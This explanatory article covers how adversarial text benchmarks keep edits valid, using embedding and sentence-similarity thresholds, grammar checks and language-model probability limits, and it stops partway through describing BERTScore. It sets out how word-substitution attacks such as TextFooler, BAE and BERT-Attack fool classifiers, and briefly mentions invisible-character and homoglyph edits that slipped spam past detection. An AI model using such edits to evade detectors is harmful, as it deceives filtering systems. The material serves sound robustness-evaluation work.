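# Keeping adversarial text edits semantically valid: similarity thresholds and BERTScore filtering in robustness benchmarks

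## What makes an adversarial text edit valid

A robustness benchmark for text measures whether a language model still answers correctly when the input is reworded, misspelled or otherwise altered. Benchmark builders usually take an existing test set, such as film reviews labeled positive or negative, and edit the items until the model gets them wrong. The results are meaningful only if the edits leave the correct answers unchanged, which is hard to check.

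*Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a sentence from a film review, "It ranks among willams' best screen work" (misspelling in the original). A sentiment classifier, a model that sorts texts into positive and negative, correctly labels it positive. Replacing "best" with either "top" or "worst" changes the label to negative. A program that only checks whether the output changed will count both edits as successful attacks. But only the first makes the classifier err, because "top" keeps the praise, while "worst" reverses it and makes negative the correct label.

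Researchers call the model under test the victim model. An adversarial example is an edited input that this model gets wrong after getting the original right. An edit is valid if it doesn't change the correct answer, so only "top" yields an adversarial example here.

### The formal condition

Let x be the original text, y its correct label and f the victim model, with f(x) = y. Zhou and colleagues require two things of the edited text:

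$$f(x_{adv}) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad C(x_{adv}, x) \geq \epsilon$$

The function C scores how close the two texts are in meaning, and the threshold ε is the lowest score the test accepts. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) had already set the same two conditions for TextFooler, a synonym-swapping attack that later studies use as a standard baseline.

Many choices of C rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a neural network assigns to a word or a sentence in such a way that related texts tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares the directions:

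$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which passes a threshold of 0.95 but not one of 0.98. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions or more.

C approximates a condition no program can compute: that the edit leaves the text's true label unchanged. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, write this condition as O(x_adv) = O(x), where O is a labelling oracle, an imagined judge who knows the true label of every text. When C disagrees with the oracle, the filter either accepts an invalid edit (a false accept) or rejects a valid one (a false reject).

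Loosening the similarity threshold accepts more invalid edits, while tightening it rejects more valid ones, and sometimes no threshold can separate the two. Levenshtein distance, a crude measure of closeness, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. "Worst" is three steps from "best", and "top" is four, so any limit that allows the valid edit from "best" to "top" also allows the invalid edit to "worst". Chen and colleagues call this problem distance-oracle misalignment, and fixing it requires a better measure.

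The true label and the model's output can combine in four ways, which Zhou and colleagues set out in a table. Applied to the review sentence, it looks like this:

| Edit | Correct label after the edit | Model's output | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| best → top | positive | positive | The model withstands the edit |
| best → top | positive | negative | A genuine error: an adversarial example |
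| best → worst | negative | positive | The model misses a real change |
| best → worst | negative | negative | A correct answer to an invalid edit |

Attacks usually search for changed outputs, so they never find edits that change the text's meaning but leave the model's output the same. Chen and colleagues call these obstinate adversarial examples and the ordinary kind fickle ones.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* gives it in a form equivalent to this one, where A(x) is the attack's edit of x:

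$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) : f(x) = y \text{ and } f(A(x)) \neq y\}}{\#\{(x,y) : f(x) = y\}}$$

In this 2025 definition, as in older ones, the y in the numerator is the label of the original text, so the edit to "worst" counts as a success. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack flips 720 of those labels. The attack success rate is 720 / 900, or 80%. If a check then finds that 540 of the 720 edits changed the correct label, 180 remain. The filtered success rate, which counts only edits that pass a stated validity check, is 180 / 900, or 20%.

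### Why text has no invisible edit

Validity was easier to ensure in early image research than it is for text. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace much of the field's focus to the discovery that a tiny shift in pixel values can change a classifier's label while the picture looks the same to a person. They call this an indistinguishable perturbation. It is automatically valid, since people won't label two pictures differently if they can't tell them apart. In a content-preserving perturbation, by contrast, the attacker may make visible changes as long as the content survives. For example, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match may crop or re-film the picture to escape automatic detection, which viewers notice but don't mind.

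A pixel value can change by an amount too small to see, but words are discrete and can't be changed in such small steps. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) concludes that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable, and *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla sentiment classifiers, makes the same point. The test for a text attack is therefore whether it preserves the content of the original, which somebody has to judge.

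Edits to character encoding are an exception. They can insert Unicode characters with no visible width or swap in homoglyphs, letters from different alphabets that look alike. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested both kinds of edit in messages sent over real phone networks; the edits survived delivery, and the messages looked identical to the originals on Android and iOS. Such edits can still affect a language model because they change the tokens it reads, the chunks into which software cuts a text, as Tran (2026) explains in *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 text perturbations. Because the reader sees the same words, these edits are almost automatically valid, unlike synonyms, paraphrases and most typos.

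### Four kinds of constraint

Attack papers long used their own definitions of success, which made their results hard to compare. Morris and colleagues proposed a common form. A goal function checks whether the attack has achieved its aim, such as causing any wrong label. A set of constraints, each a yes-or-no test on the pair of texts, determines whether the edit is acceptable. The attack succeeds only if it meets the goal and every constraint. The condition C ≥ ε above is one such constraint, in which the threshold ε turns the score C into a yes or a no.

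They sort constraints into four groups and show a violation of each with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- **Semantics:** the meaning must survive. "A winter's day" breaks this.
- **Grammaticality:** the edit must not damage the grammar, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- **Overlap:** the two texts must stay close as strings of characters. A version with "5umm3r's" and a mangled "compare" strays too far, even if a patient reader can decode it.
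- **Non-suspicion:** the text must not look altered. "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical and keeps the sense, but it sits oddly in a sonnet.

Real attacks produce various kinds of violations. In film reviews that Morris and colleagues inspected, TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling", "a grating, emaciated flick" to "a grates, lanky flick", and "great character interaction" to "gargantuan character interaction".

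The constraints an attack must meet depend on its purpose. A plagiarised essay meant to evade a detector needs correct grammar, while text in a pirated PDF does not need to avoid suspicion, because its readers are willing participants. Misspelling words sacrifices grammaticality, and paraphrasing whole sentences sacrifices overlap with the original text.

The semantics constraint matters most for a benchmark. An edit from "best" to "worst" is grammatical, changes few characters and looks natural, so it satisfies the other three constraints, but it is still invalid because it reverses the meaning.

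### Same meaning, same label

Benchmark builders mostly preserve a text's meaning because the correct answer should then stay the same. Morris and colleagues point out that an edit can preserve meaning and still change the correct answer. In a task that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, for example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" may keep the meaning but can move the passage from one class to the other. The same should hold for any task where the correct answer depends on style rather than content.

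An edit can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, changed "San Jose" to "Denver" in a tweet to an airline. The tweet now concerns another city, but its sentiment is the same, so a sentiment classifier's prediction should not change. Chen and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" supports the conclusion that we should have some outdoor activities. Replacing "great" with "bad" reverses the description of the weather, but the conclusion still follows from the second half of the sentence.

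In tasks with two texts, an edit's validity can depend on whether it changes one text or both. Ribeiro and colleagues tested models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. Changing a person's name in both questions preserves the pair's label, but changing "England" to "Turkey" in only one of two duplicate questions about population means they are no longer duplicates.

An edit can therefore be judged by two standards. Label preservation means that a reader would give the edited text the same task label as the original. Meaning preservation, usually the stricter standard, means that a reader would say the two texts mean the same. Even a perfect meaning filter would make errors by the label standard. It would discard the Denver tweet on a sentiment benchmark although the label is unchanged (a false reject), and accept "wherefore" on the task about periods of English although the label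 changes (a false accept).

Published studies define "valid" differently. Jin and colleagues list an unchanged human label, unchanged meaning and fluent language as separate requirements. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, define validity by the class label and ask about meaning separately. Zhou and colleagues define it by meaning and reason that preserving the meaning will also preserve the label. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a benchmark of sensitivity to rewording, call an edit "semantics-preserving" if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost, which is much closer to preserving the label than the meaning. A figure such as "90% valid" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question the judges answered.

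### Where a filter can act

The earliest place for a filter is inside the search for an edit. TextFooler works this way:

1. It deletes each word in turn to find out which ones matter most to the victim model's prediction.
2. For the most important word it collects synonyms with the same part of speech and tries each one in the sentence.
3. A sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector, supplies a cosine similarity for each candidate, and candidates below the threshold drop out.
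4. If any survivor flips the prediction, TextFooler picks the one most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the word that most lowers the model's confidence in the right label, and moves on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues describe step 3 as comparing each candidate with the original text, but their pseudocode compares it with the text as edited so far. With the second method, a series of small changes can each pass even if the final text is very different from the original.

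*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) is a software library that makes the parts of such attacks interchangeable, so a researcher can change the constraints without changing the search method. In experiments by Morris and colleagues on film reviews, switching between two search methods changed the attack success rate by less than four percentage points, while switching from TextFooler's constraints to stricter ones cut it by about eighty points.

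Filtering inside the search has to be fast. TextFooler queried BERT, a language model from 2018, an average of 166 times for film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 times for reviews of about 215 words. Human readers could not check edits at that pace, which is a large part of why automatic similarity scores dominate this stage.

The builder can also filter edits after the attack finishes, scoring each one and discarding those below the threshold. Zhou and colleagues compute a revised success rate this way, counting discarded edits as failed attacks. Filtering afterwards allows a slower but better scoring method, and it works on edits from any source. But it can make an attack look weaker than it is, because the attack might have found a valid edit of the same text if the test had run during the search.

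Finally, human readers check the edits that remain after automatic filtering. AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of the GLUE language tasks, used five annotators for each edited item that passed its automatic screen.

 

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, kept an item only if at least four of five readers agreed on a label and that label matched the original. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) had people and a language model rewrite truthful statements to make them seem deceptive, then asked 349 participants to judge whether the changes followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. This standard allows more new detail than requiring identical meaning would.

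Human readers are slow and expensive, but their judgments can test whether an automatic filter works, which the filter's own scores cannot do. A filtered search returns only edits that pass the filter, so a high final similarity score is weak evidence of validity. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once someone optimises against it. A similarity threshold inside an attack can fail in the same way.

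### What an invalid item does to a score

Benchmarks normally keep the original label for the edited text. If the edit changes the correct answer, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the benchmark understates its robustness. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the share of valid edits can be as low as 65.5%. On such a test set, a flawless model would score 65.5%, and a model that ignored the edits would score higher.

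Searching for failures makes this worse because it selects for invalid edits. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 edits, and 50 of them change the right answer. A good model might give the new right answer for 45 of those 50 and make mistakes on 19 of the 950 harmless edits. The attack counts all 64 changed answers as successes, although 45 of them, or 70%, are correct. If a better model made mistakes on only 10 harmless edits, that share would rise to 82%. These numbers are invented, but in general, the fewer real errors a model makes, the larger the share of its apparent failures that come from invalid edits.

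Brittlebench avoids this selection because it applies fixed types of edits without searching for ones that make a particular model fail. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 2,400 items from the four riskiest types, such as typos and split words, and it found that the edit had damaged the question in only five. Some of the damage came from very small changes, such as one to the phrase "greater than". The low damage rate is probably only partly due to the lack of a search, since the edits are also milder than those of a synonym attack.

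Invalid items also reward the wrong behaviour, because a model earns credit for overlooking a real change in meaning. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in training. As they trained BERT on an inference task to keep the same answer when words were replaced with synonyms, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of antonym attacks, which succeed when the model does not change its answer, rose from 56% to 63%.

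## Limits on single-word replacements

Word-swapping attacks filter a list of candidate replacements for each word. If most of the candidates are bad, even a fairly accurate filter can pass more bad words than good ones. For example, if a list holds one good replacement and 29 bad ones, a filter that keeps the good one and rejects 90% of the bad ones still passes about three bad words.

### Where the candidates come from

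PWWS, an attack from 2019, takes its replacement candidates from WordNet, a lexical database that lists synonyms for each sense of an English word. PWWS pools the synonyms of every sense, so some candidates don't fit the context. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, illustrate this with the review "I highly recommend it". "Recommend" can mean to express a good opinion of something, with the synonym "commend", or to push for something, with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". Only "commend" fits the review, but "urge" and "advocate" become candidates too.

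TextFooler takes a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Ordinary word embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, which is often true of opposites such as "good" and "bad". Counter-fitting corrects this by adjusting the trained embeddings to pull synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart. Each word still has the same vector in every sentence. For "sets" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", the neighbours include "establishes" and "determines", but also "betting", "gaming" and "toys".

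Other attacks get their candidates from a masked language model, such as BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. In infilling, the attack hides a word and takes the model's most probable predictions as candidates. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses this method and illustrates its appeal with the sentence "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym list that ignores context may offer "broke" for "poor", while a model that uses the rest of the sentence can offer "terrible". *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents CLARE, an attack that also uses infilling. Besides replacing words, CLARE can insert them ("I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend") or merge two into one ("New York" becomes "York").

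BERT-Attack uses reconstruction, in which the attack leaves the word visible and takes the model's predictions for that position. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) explains this choice with the sentence "I like the cat". If "cat" is hidden, "dog" is just as good a guess, so the model has no way to favour words close to the original. Reconstruction also needs less computation, because one pass through the model gives candidates for every position, while infilling needs a new pass for each hidden word. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so the attack has to combine the predictions for each piece. With 48 predictions per piece, a two-piece word has 48² = 2,304 possible replacements.

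Chiang and Lee assign infilling to BERT-Attack and reconstruction to BAE, but the two attack papers describe the reverse. The mix-up does not affect their measurements of the two methods, because they ran each one themselves.

TextFooler and BAE use 50 candidate replacements per word, and BERT-Attack uses 48. A shorter list may contain fewer unsuitable words but tends to lower the attack success rate. TextAttack now defaults to eight candidates for BERT-Attack to keep the running time manageable, so results from the toolkit may not match those in the original paper.

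### How many candidates are synonyms

Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier for AG-News, a dataset of news items in four topics. They used a program to identify the sense of each replaced word in its sentence, then checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms in the identified sense and 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense. Most of the rest changed only the form of the word. In one item, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and "blood" became "lineage" in a passage about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood.

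An appendix to the same paper gives slightly different figures for these 26,600 swaps: 16.2% matched, 73.2% mismatched and 6.7% in no category. In both versions, about three-quarters of the swaps use the wrong sense. The true share could be lower, because errors by the program that picks the senses can cause a good synonym to be counted as a mismatch.

For the other three sources, Chiang and Lee generated 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had changed in AG-News. The table shows how many of the 30 were sense-matched synonyms on average, along with some of the candidates for "sets" in the spaceflight headline.

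| Source | Attacks that use it | Some candidates for "sets" | Sense-matched synonyms per 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | TextFooler | establishes, determines, betting, toys | 0.22 |
| Infilling | BAE, CLARE | announced, predicted, google, from | 0.08 |
| Reconstruction | BERT-Attack | establishes, announces, reaches, lists | 0.14 |

Even the best source supplies only about one sense-matched synonym for every five words to be replaced. Synonyms for other senses of the word add between 0.36 and 1.01 words per list, and other forms of the same word add between 0.57 and 1.55. More than 27 of the 30 candidates are what Chiang and Lee call "others", words that WordNet lists as neither synonyms nor antonyms of the original word and that are not forms of it.

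### Are words outside the synonym sets invalid?

Chiang and Lee treat the "others" as mostly invalid. They reason that a word is unlikely to preserve the meaning if WordNet does not list it as a synonym, and they call synonymy a minimum requirement. Many of their examples support this, such as replacing "team" with "helicopter". But "announces" is a good replacement for "sets" in the spaceflight headline, although WordNet does not list them as synonyms. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that they did not ask people to judge the "others".

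Human judgments from other studies suggest that the assumption is too strict, at least for labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues asked readers to sort unedited and TextFooler-edited AG-News items into the four topics. The readers chose the original label for 70.1% of the edited items and 71% of the unedited ones. The figure for unedited items is low partly because topics such as business and technology overlap. Chiang and Lee classified 91% of TextFooler's swaps on AG-News as "others". The two studies attacked separately trained models, so the edited texts differ, but if most "others" changed the correct label, readers would have chosen the original label far less often for the edited items.

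This result is weak evidence about whether the edits preserve meaning, because a news item can keep its topic even when the edits garble it. One edited item reports a "driver culprit in burglaries of 50,000 pitchers of Moosehead beer", which is still recognisably about a theft. The evidence on meaning is mixed. Chiang and Lee cite an earlier human evaluation in which edits by TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE failed to preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues, however, built a stricter version of TextFooler, and readers of its edited reviews rated meaning preservation at about 4 out of 5 on average. Chiang and Lee class 43% of this stricter version's swaps as "others" and only 4% as sense-matched synonyms. Their figures come from news and the ratings from reviews, so the two are only loosely comparable, but ratings that high would be surprising if nearly all the "others" destroyed the meaning.

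A WordNet check is therefore useful for spotting a poor source of candidate words, but it does not measure whether an edit is valid. Rejecting every word outside the synonym set would discard many valid edits and still let through some invalid ones, since a listed synonym may not fit the words around it.

### Minimum similarity between word embeddings

The most common filter on a candidate is a minimum cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the original word. TextFooler requires at least 0.5 in the counter-fitted space. A genetic-algorithm attack from 2018 also has a limit of 0.5, but there it is the maximum squared distance between the two vectors. Morris and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. For vectors of length 1,

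$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

A squared distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.75, so the genetic attack's limit is much stricter than TextFooler's minimum cosine of 0.5. Morris and colleagues chose a minimum cosine of 0.9 after asking people to judge pairs of words.

Chiang and Lee tested how well any such threshold could work. They paired the sense-matched synonyms with one type of bad replacement at a time and used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well cosine similarity separated the two groups. Precision is the share of accepted words that are good, and recall is the share of good words that the filter accepts. The area combines the two over all possible thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1.0 and, in their set-up, a random one scores 0.5.

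| Type of bad replacement | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms of a different sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter separates antonyms from true synonyms almost perfectly, as counter-fitting is designed to do. It does poorly on words that are synonyms only in a different sense, because a word has the same vector in all its senses. It does worse than chance on other forms of the same word, because a form like "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the threshold therefore removes good synonyms faster than it removes wrongly inflected verbs.

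The test leaves out the "others", which make up about nine-tenths of the candidates. Random words are a poor substitute for them because TextFooler's candidates are the nearest neighbours of the original word, with much higher similarities than random words. The scores of 0.900 and 0.919 probably overstate how well the filter handles unsuitable candidates in a real attack.

The threshold has a large effect on attacks. When Morris and colleagues removed it from their stricter version of TextFooler, the attack success rate rose from 10.6% to 52.9% on short film reviews and from 5.3% to 74.6% on Yelp, a dataset of business reviews. These increases show that the threshold blocks many edits, but not how many of those edits were invalid.

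### Part of speech, stopwords and repeated edits

A part-of-speech filter requires a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word. BAE applies this rule to all its replacements. TextFooler lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which helps explain why it changed "Unions representing workers" to "Syndicates portrayal worker" in one AG-News item. Even without this exception, the filter cannot stop reversals of meaning such as "good" to "bad", since both words are adjectives.

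Many attacks also prohibit replacing stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") and editing the same word twice. TextAttack's version of CLARE includes both bans. To explain the ban on repeated edits, Li, Zhang and colleagues give the example of merging "New York" into "Seattle" and then replacing "Seattle" with "Boston". The bans restrict where an attack can make changes, but they do not test whether the new word is suitable.

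### Grammar checkers

LanguageTool, an open-source proofreader, combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on unusual word sequences. An attack can use it to reject any edit that adds a grammatical error. Morris and colleagues ran it on edited reviews and found that half of TextFooler's edits increased the number of errors. Some were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 texts edited by TextFooler and the genetic attack, "a" or "an" appeared before a plural 294 times, as in "a grates, lanky flick", up from 20 in the originals.

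LanguageTool also misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG-News items in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed the verb forms by a rule designed to make every sentence ungrammatical. One edited item began "IBM to hires even more new workers". On average, they changed 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors.

Morris and colleagues added LanguageTool to their stricter attack and reported that none of the attack's edits introduced grammatical errors, but they checked this only with LanguageTool itself. Chiang and Lee examined the attack's edits on AG-News and found that 43% of the swaps replaced a word with another form of itself, often ungrammatically. For example, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted", and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed". The high cosine threshold favours such forms, and the grammar checker often misses them. These edits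 are clumsy but rarely change the correct label, so they matter more for a benchmark meant to contain natural text than for one that only needs correct labels.

The checker also blocks few attacks. Removing it raised the stricter attack's success rate on short film reviews only from 10.6% to 11.6%. Those reviews are all in lower case, with spaces around the punctuation, which makes them hard for LanguageTool to parse.

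### Limits on the word modification rate

The word modification rate is the number of changed words divided by the total number of words. A limit of 40% allows 8 changes in a 20-word review and 86 in a 215-word review. TextAttack uses this limit in its version of BERT-Attack and quotes one of the attack's creators as saying that it was meant to avoid too many queries on very hard texts. The limit was not mainly a safeguard for meaning, and the attack rarely reaches it. On film reviews averaging 215 words, BERT-Attack changed only 4.4% of the words, or about nine.

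The same percentage limit also allows fewer changes in shorter texts. Garg and Ramakrishnan varied the limit on TREC, a dataset of short questions classified by type. At 50%, the attack could change only three or four words. The classifiers were fairly robust up to a limit of 20%, and the attacks gained little from limits above 40% to 50%. For short texts, a fixed number of words may be easier to interpret. An example in TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* allows at most two changed words. Each replacement must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word and the same part of speech, and the attack cannot change stopwords or change the same word twice.

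Attacks that insert or merge words need a rule for counting changed words. Li, Zhang and colleagues count an insertion as one changed word. They count a merge as one if it keeps either of the original words and as two if it keeps neither. Benchmarks with different counting rules can give different rates for the same edit.

Changing fewer words usually preserves more of the meaning, but a single replacement can reverse it. Replacing "best" with "worst" in "It ranks among willams' best screen work" changes one word in seven, or 14%, which would satisfy even AdvGLUE's 15% limit.

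### Language-model probability limits

An attack can use a language model to estimate how likely a replacement word is in its context and reject words that would look out of place. Attack designers have done this in three main ways: by comparing the word's probability with that of the original, by requiring a minimum probability, or by limiting the perplexity of the text.

Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, used the relative form with GPT-2, a language model that predicts each word from the words before it. The attack rejected a replacement w′ if its log-probability was lower than that of the original word w by 2.0 or more. An accepted word therefore had to satisfy

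$$\log p(w') > \log p(w) - 2.0$$

With natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine-learning software, this means p(w′) > e⁻² × p(w), so the new word can be up to about 7.4 times less likely than the original. If GPT-2 gives the original word a probability of 2%, the replacement needs a probability above about 0.27%. Morris does not state the base of the logarithm. In base 10, the same limit would allow a word up to 100 times less likely.

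The limit depends on the original word's probability, so it is stricter for predictable words than for surprising ones. A word with a probability of 50% needs a replacement with a probability above 6.8%, while a word at 0.01% can be replaced by one at 0.0014%.

In the paper, CLARE instead accepts a new word only if the masked language model gives it a probability above 0.005 and the edited text passes a sentence-similarity threshold. Together the two limits leave an average of 42 candidates from a vocabulary of 50,265. TextAttack's version lowers the minimum probability to 0.0005 for replacements and zero for insertions, keeps 0.005 for merges, and considers at most 50 candidates for each kind of edit. In their code release, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the TextAttack version as a third-party implementation. Citing only CLARE therefore doesn't specify which probability limit a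 benchmark used.

It can also be unclear what a limit measures. The version of BAE in OpenAttack, another toolkit, requires a minimum "prediction score" of 0.3. If that score were a probability, at most three words could pass at any position, so anyone using this setting in a benchmark needs to establish what the score measures.

Li, Zhang and colleagues removed CLARE's probability limit and used 200 randomly drawn words as candidates. The attack success rate rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, but the average number of added grammatical errors rose from 0.17 to 0.71, so the limit evidently greatly helps keep the text readable. When they removed the sentence-similarity threshold instead, the success rate rose only to 82.4% and the number of grammatical errors did not increase.

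The third approach, a perplexity limit, scores the whole text. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and a lower value means that the text is more predictable. For a text of N tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. Replacing the last token with one that is eight times less likely doubles the perplexity to 20. In a text of 30 tokens, the same change would raise the perplexity by about 7%. A fixed limit on the increase therefore becomes weaker as texts get longer, unless the builder measures perplexity only around the edit.

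Li, Zhang and colleagues added a perplexity filter to TextFooler that kept only the best-scoring 20% of candidates for each word, with GPT-2 as the judge:

| Dataset | Filter | Attack success rate | Perplexity of edited texts | Added grammatical errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | None | 77.0% | 163.3 | 1.23 |
| Yelp | Best 20% | 34.0% | 90.0 | 1.21 |
| AG-News | None | 56.1% | 331.3 | 1.43 |
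| AG-News | Best 20% | 23.1% | 144.6 | 1.07 |

The filter more than halved the success rate on both datasets, but on Yelp it barely changed the number of grammatical errors. This may be partly because the filter keeps the best 20% of candidates even when all of them are bad. The drop in perplexity is weaker evidence of better text than it looks, because the filter and the evaluation used the same small version of GPT-2.

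### Why a probable word can be an antonym

When an attack masks the verb in "I love this movie", the remaining words do not show which opinion the writer held. A masked language model will assign high probability to both "love" and "hate", because it learned from text that contains both sentences. In a similar example from Garg and Ramakrishnan, BERT may replace "good" in "the food was good" with "bad", which fits the grammar and context but reverses the sentiment.

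As an invented example, suppose the model gives "love" a probability of 30% and "hate" 10%. "Hate" is far above CLARE's minimum of 0.5%. "Love" is only three times as likely, so "hate" would also pass a relative limit of 7.4 times. "Hate" is a verb and not a stopword, and the new sentence is grammatical. Changing one of the four words gives a modification rate of 25%, below BERT-Attack's limit of 40%.

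Morris confirmed that this happens with real text by building an attack that replaced words with their antonyms, subject to the GPT-2 limit described above. In a review that began "it may please those who love movies", the attack changed "please" to "displease" and "love" to "hate", and both replacements passed. In another text, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down".

Reconstruction lets the model see the original word, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In Chiang and Lee's lists of 30 candidates, reconstruction produced slightly more antonyms than infilling, an average of 0.09 compared with 0.06. Both figures come from news, and reviews may produce more antonyms because they contain more words of praise and blame. Li, Ma and colleagues note that BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms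 on sentiment tasks. A threshold in the counter-fitted embedding space would also catch most of them.

Neither remedy catches every probable word that changes the meaning. In an inference task, CLARE turned "nothing happened" into "nothing unexpected happened". The inserted word is fluent and is not an antonym of anything in the sentence, but the edited sentence no longer rules out that something expected happened.

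## Measuring sentence similarity with encoders and BERTScore

An edit can satisfy every word-level limit and still change the meaning of a sentence, so most attacks also compare the sentence, or the text around the edit, before and after the change. A sentence encoder turns each text into a single vector so that the two vectors can be compared, while BERTScore matches individual tokens and averages their similarities.

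### One vector per text

The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which TextFooler, BAE and many later attacks rely on, turns text of any length into a vector of fixed size, so an attack can compare any two texts by the cosine between their vectors. According to Morris, TextFooler and BAE require a cosine of at least 0.5. TextBugger, a 2018 attack that mixes misspellings with synonyms, requires 0.8.

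For one film review in Morris's tests, replacing "however" with "still" and "disgust" with "horror" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96. Replacing three words of the same review with antonyms gave 0.92, so both edits pass even the stricter threshold. The cosine also doesn't show which words caused a difference, and it depends heavily on how much unchanged text surrounds the edit.

### Whole texts and windows

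A simplified encoder shows the effect of length. Suppose the vector of a text is the sum of its word vectors, and all the word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If an attack replaces one of n different words with a new one, the cosine between the old and new texts is

$$\cos = \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| Words compared | Cosine after one replacement |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.933 |
| 20 | 0.950 |
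| 43 | 0.977 |
| 215 | 0.995 |

With a threshold of 0.98, the attack could change four words in a 215-word review but none in a 43-word news item. Real encoders do more than add up word vectors, but Morris describes the same trend, with one replacement affecting the score less as the text gets longer.

TextFooler and BAE avoid this by comparing only a 15-word window, made up of the edited word and seven words on each side. In the simplified model, one replacement then gives a similarity of 0.933 in any text of at least 15 words, so the threshold is equally strict for short and long texts.

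The window can start and end in the middle of a sentence, and it leaves out a "not" eight words before the edit. Morris encoded the whole input instead, because both USE and BERTScore were developed for complete texts. A window also captures little of the combined effect of several edits. If an attack replaces ten words in a 215-word review, each more than 15 words from the next, every window contains one replacement and scores 0.933, and no test covers all ten together.

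Edits close together cause a different problem if the attack compares each candidate with the text as edited so far, as in TextFooler's pseudocode. Suppose it replaces five words in the same 15-word window. In the simplified model, each version scores 0.933 against the one before, but the final version shares only ten words with the original and scores 10/15, or 0.667. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) gives this as one reason for TextFooler's high success rate. When the study fixed this problem and added data augmentation as a defence, the attack succeeded far less often than its creators had reported.

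The original results are consistent with this explanation. In attacks on BERT on one inference dataset, Jin and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.45 between original and edited texts, below the 0.5 threshold that Morris gives for each edit. The sentences' short length may also contribute, since Jin and colleagues found the measure more stable for texts of more than ten words. A benchmark builder can prevent the drift by comparing every candidate with the original text, then scoring the finished edit again in windows and as a whole.

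### How BERTScore compares tokens

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced a score for judging computer-generated text, such as a translation, against a reference written by a person. In a robustness benchmark, the original text serves as the reference and the edited text as the candidate. The calculation has four steps:

1. A language model such as BERT splits both texts into tokens and gives each token a contextual embedding, a vector that depends on the rest of the text. The word "sets" gets one vector in "sets a launch date" and another in "chess sets".
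2. The program computes the cosine between every token of one text and every token of the other.
3. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. This matching is greedy: the program makes each choice separately, so two tokens can share the same partner.
4. It averages the similarities of the pairs.

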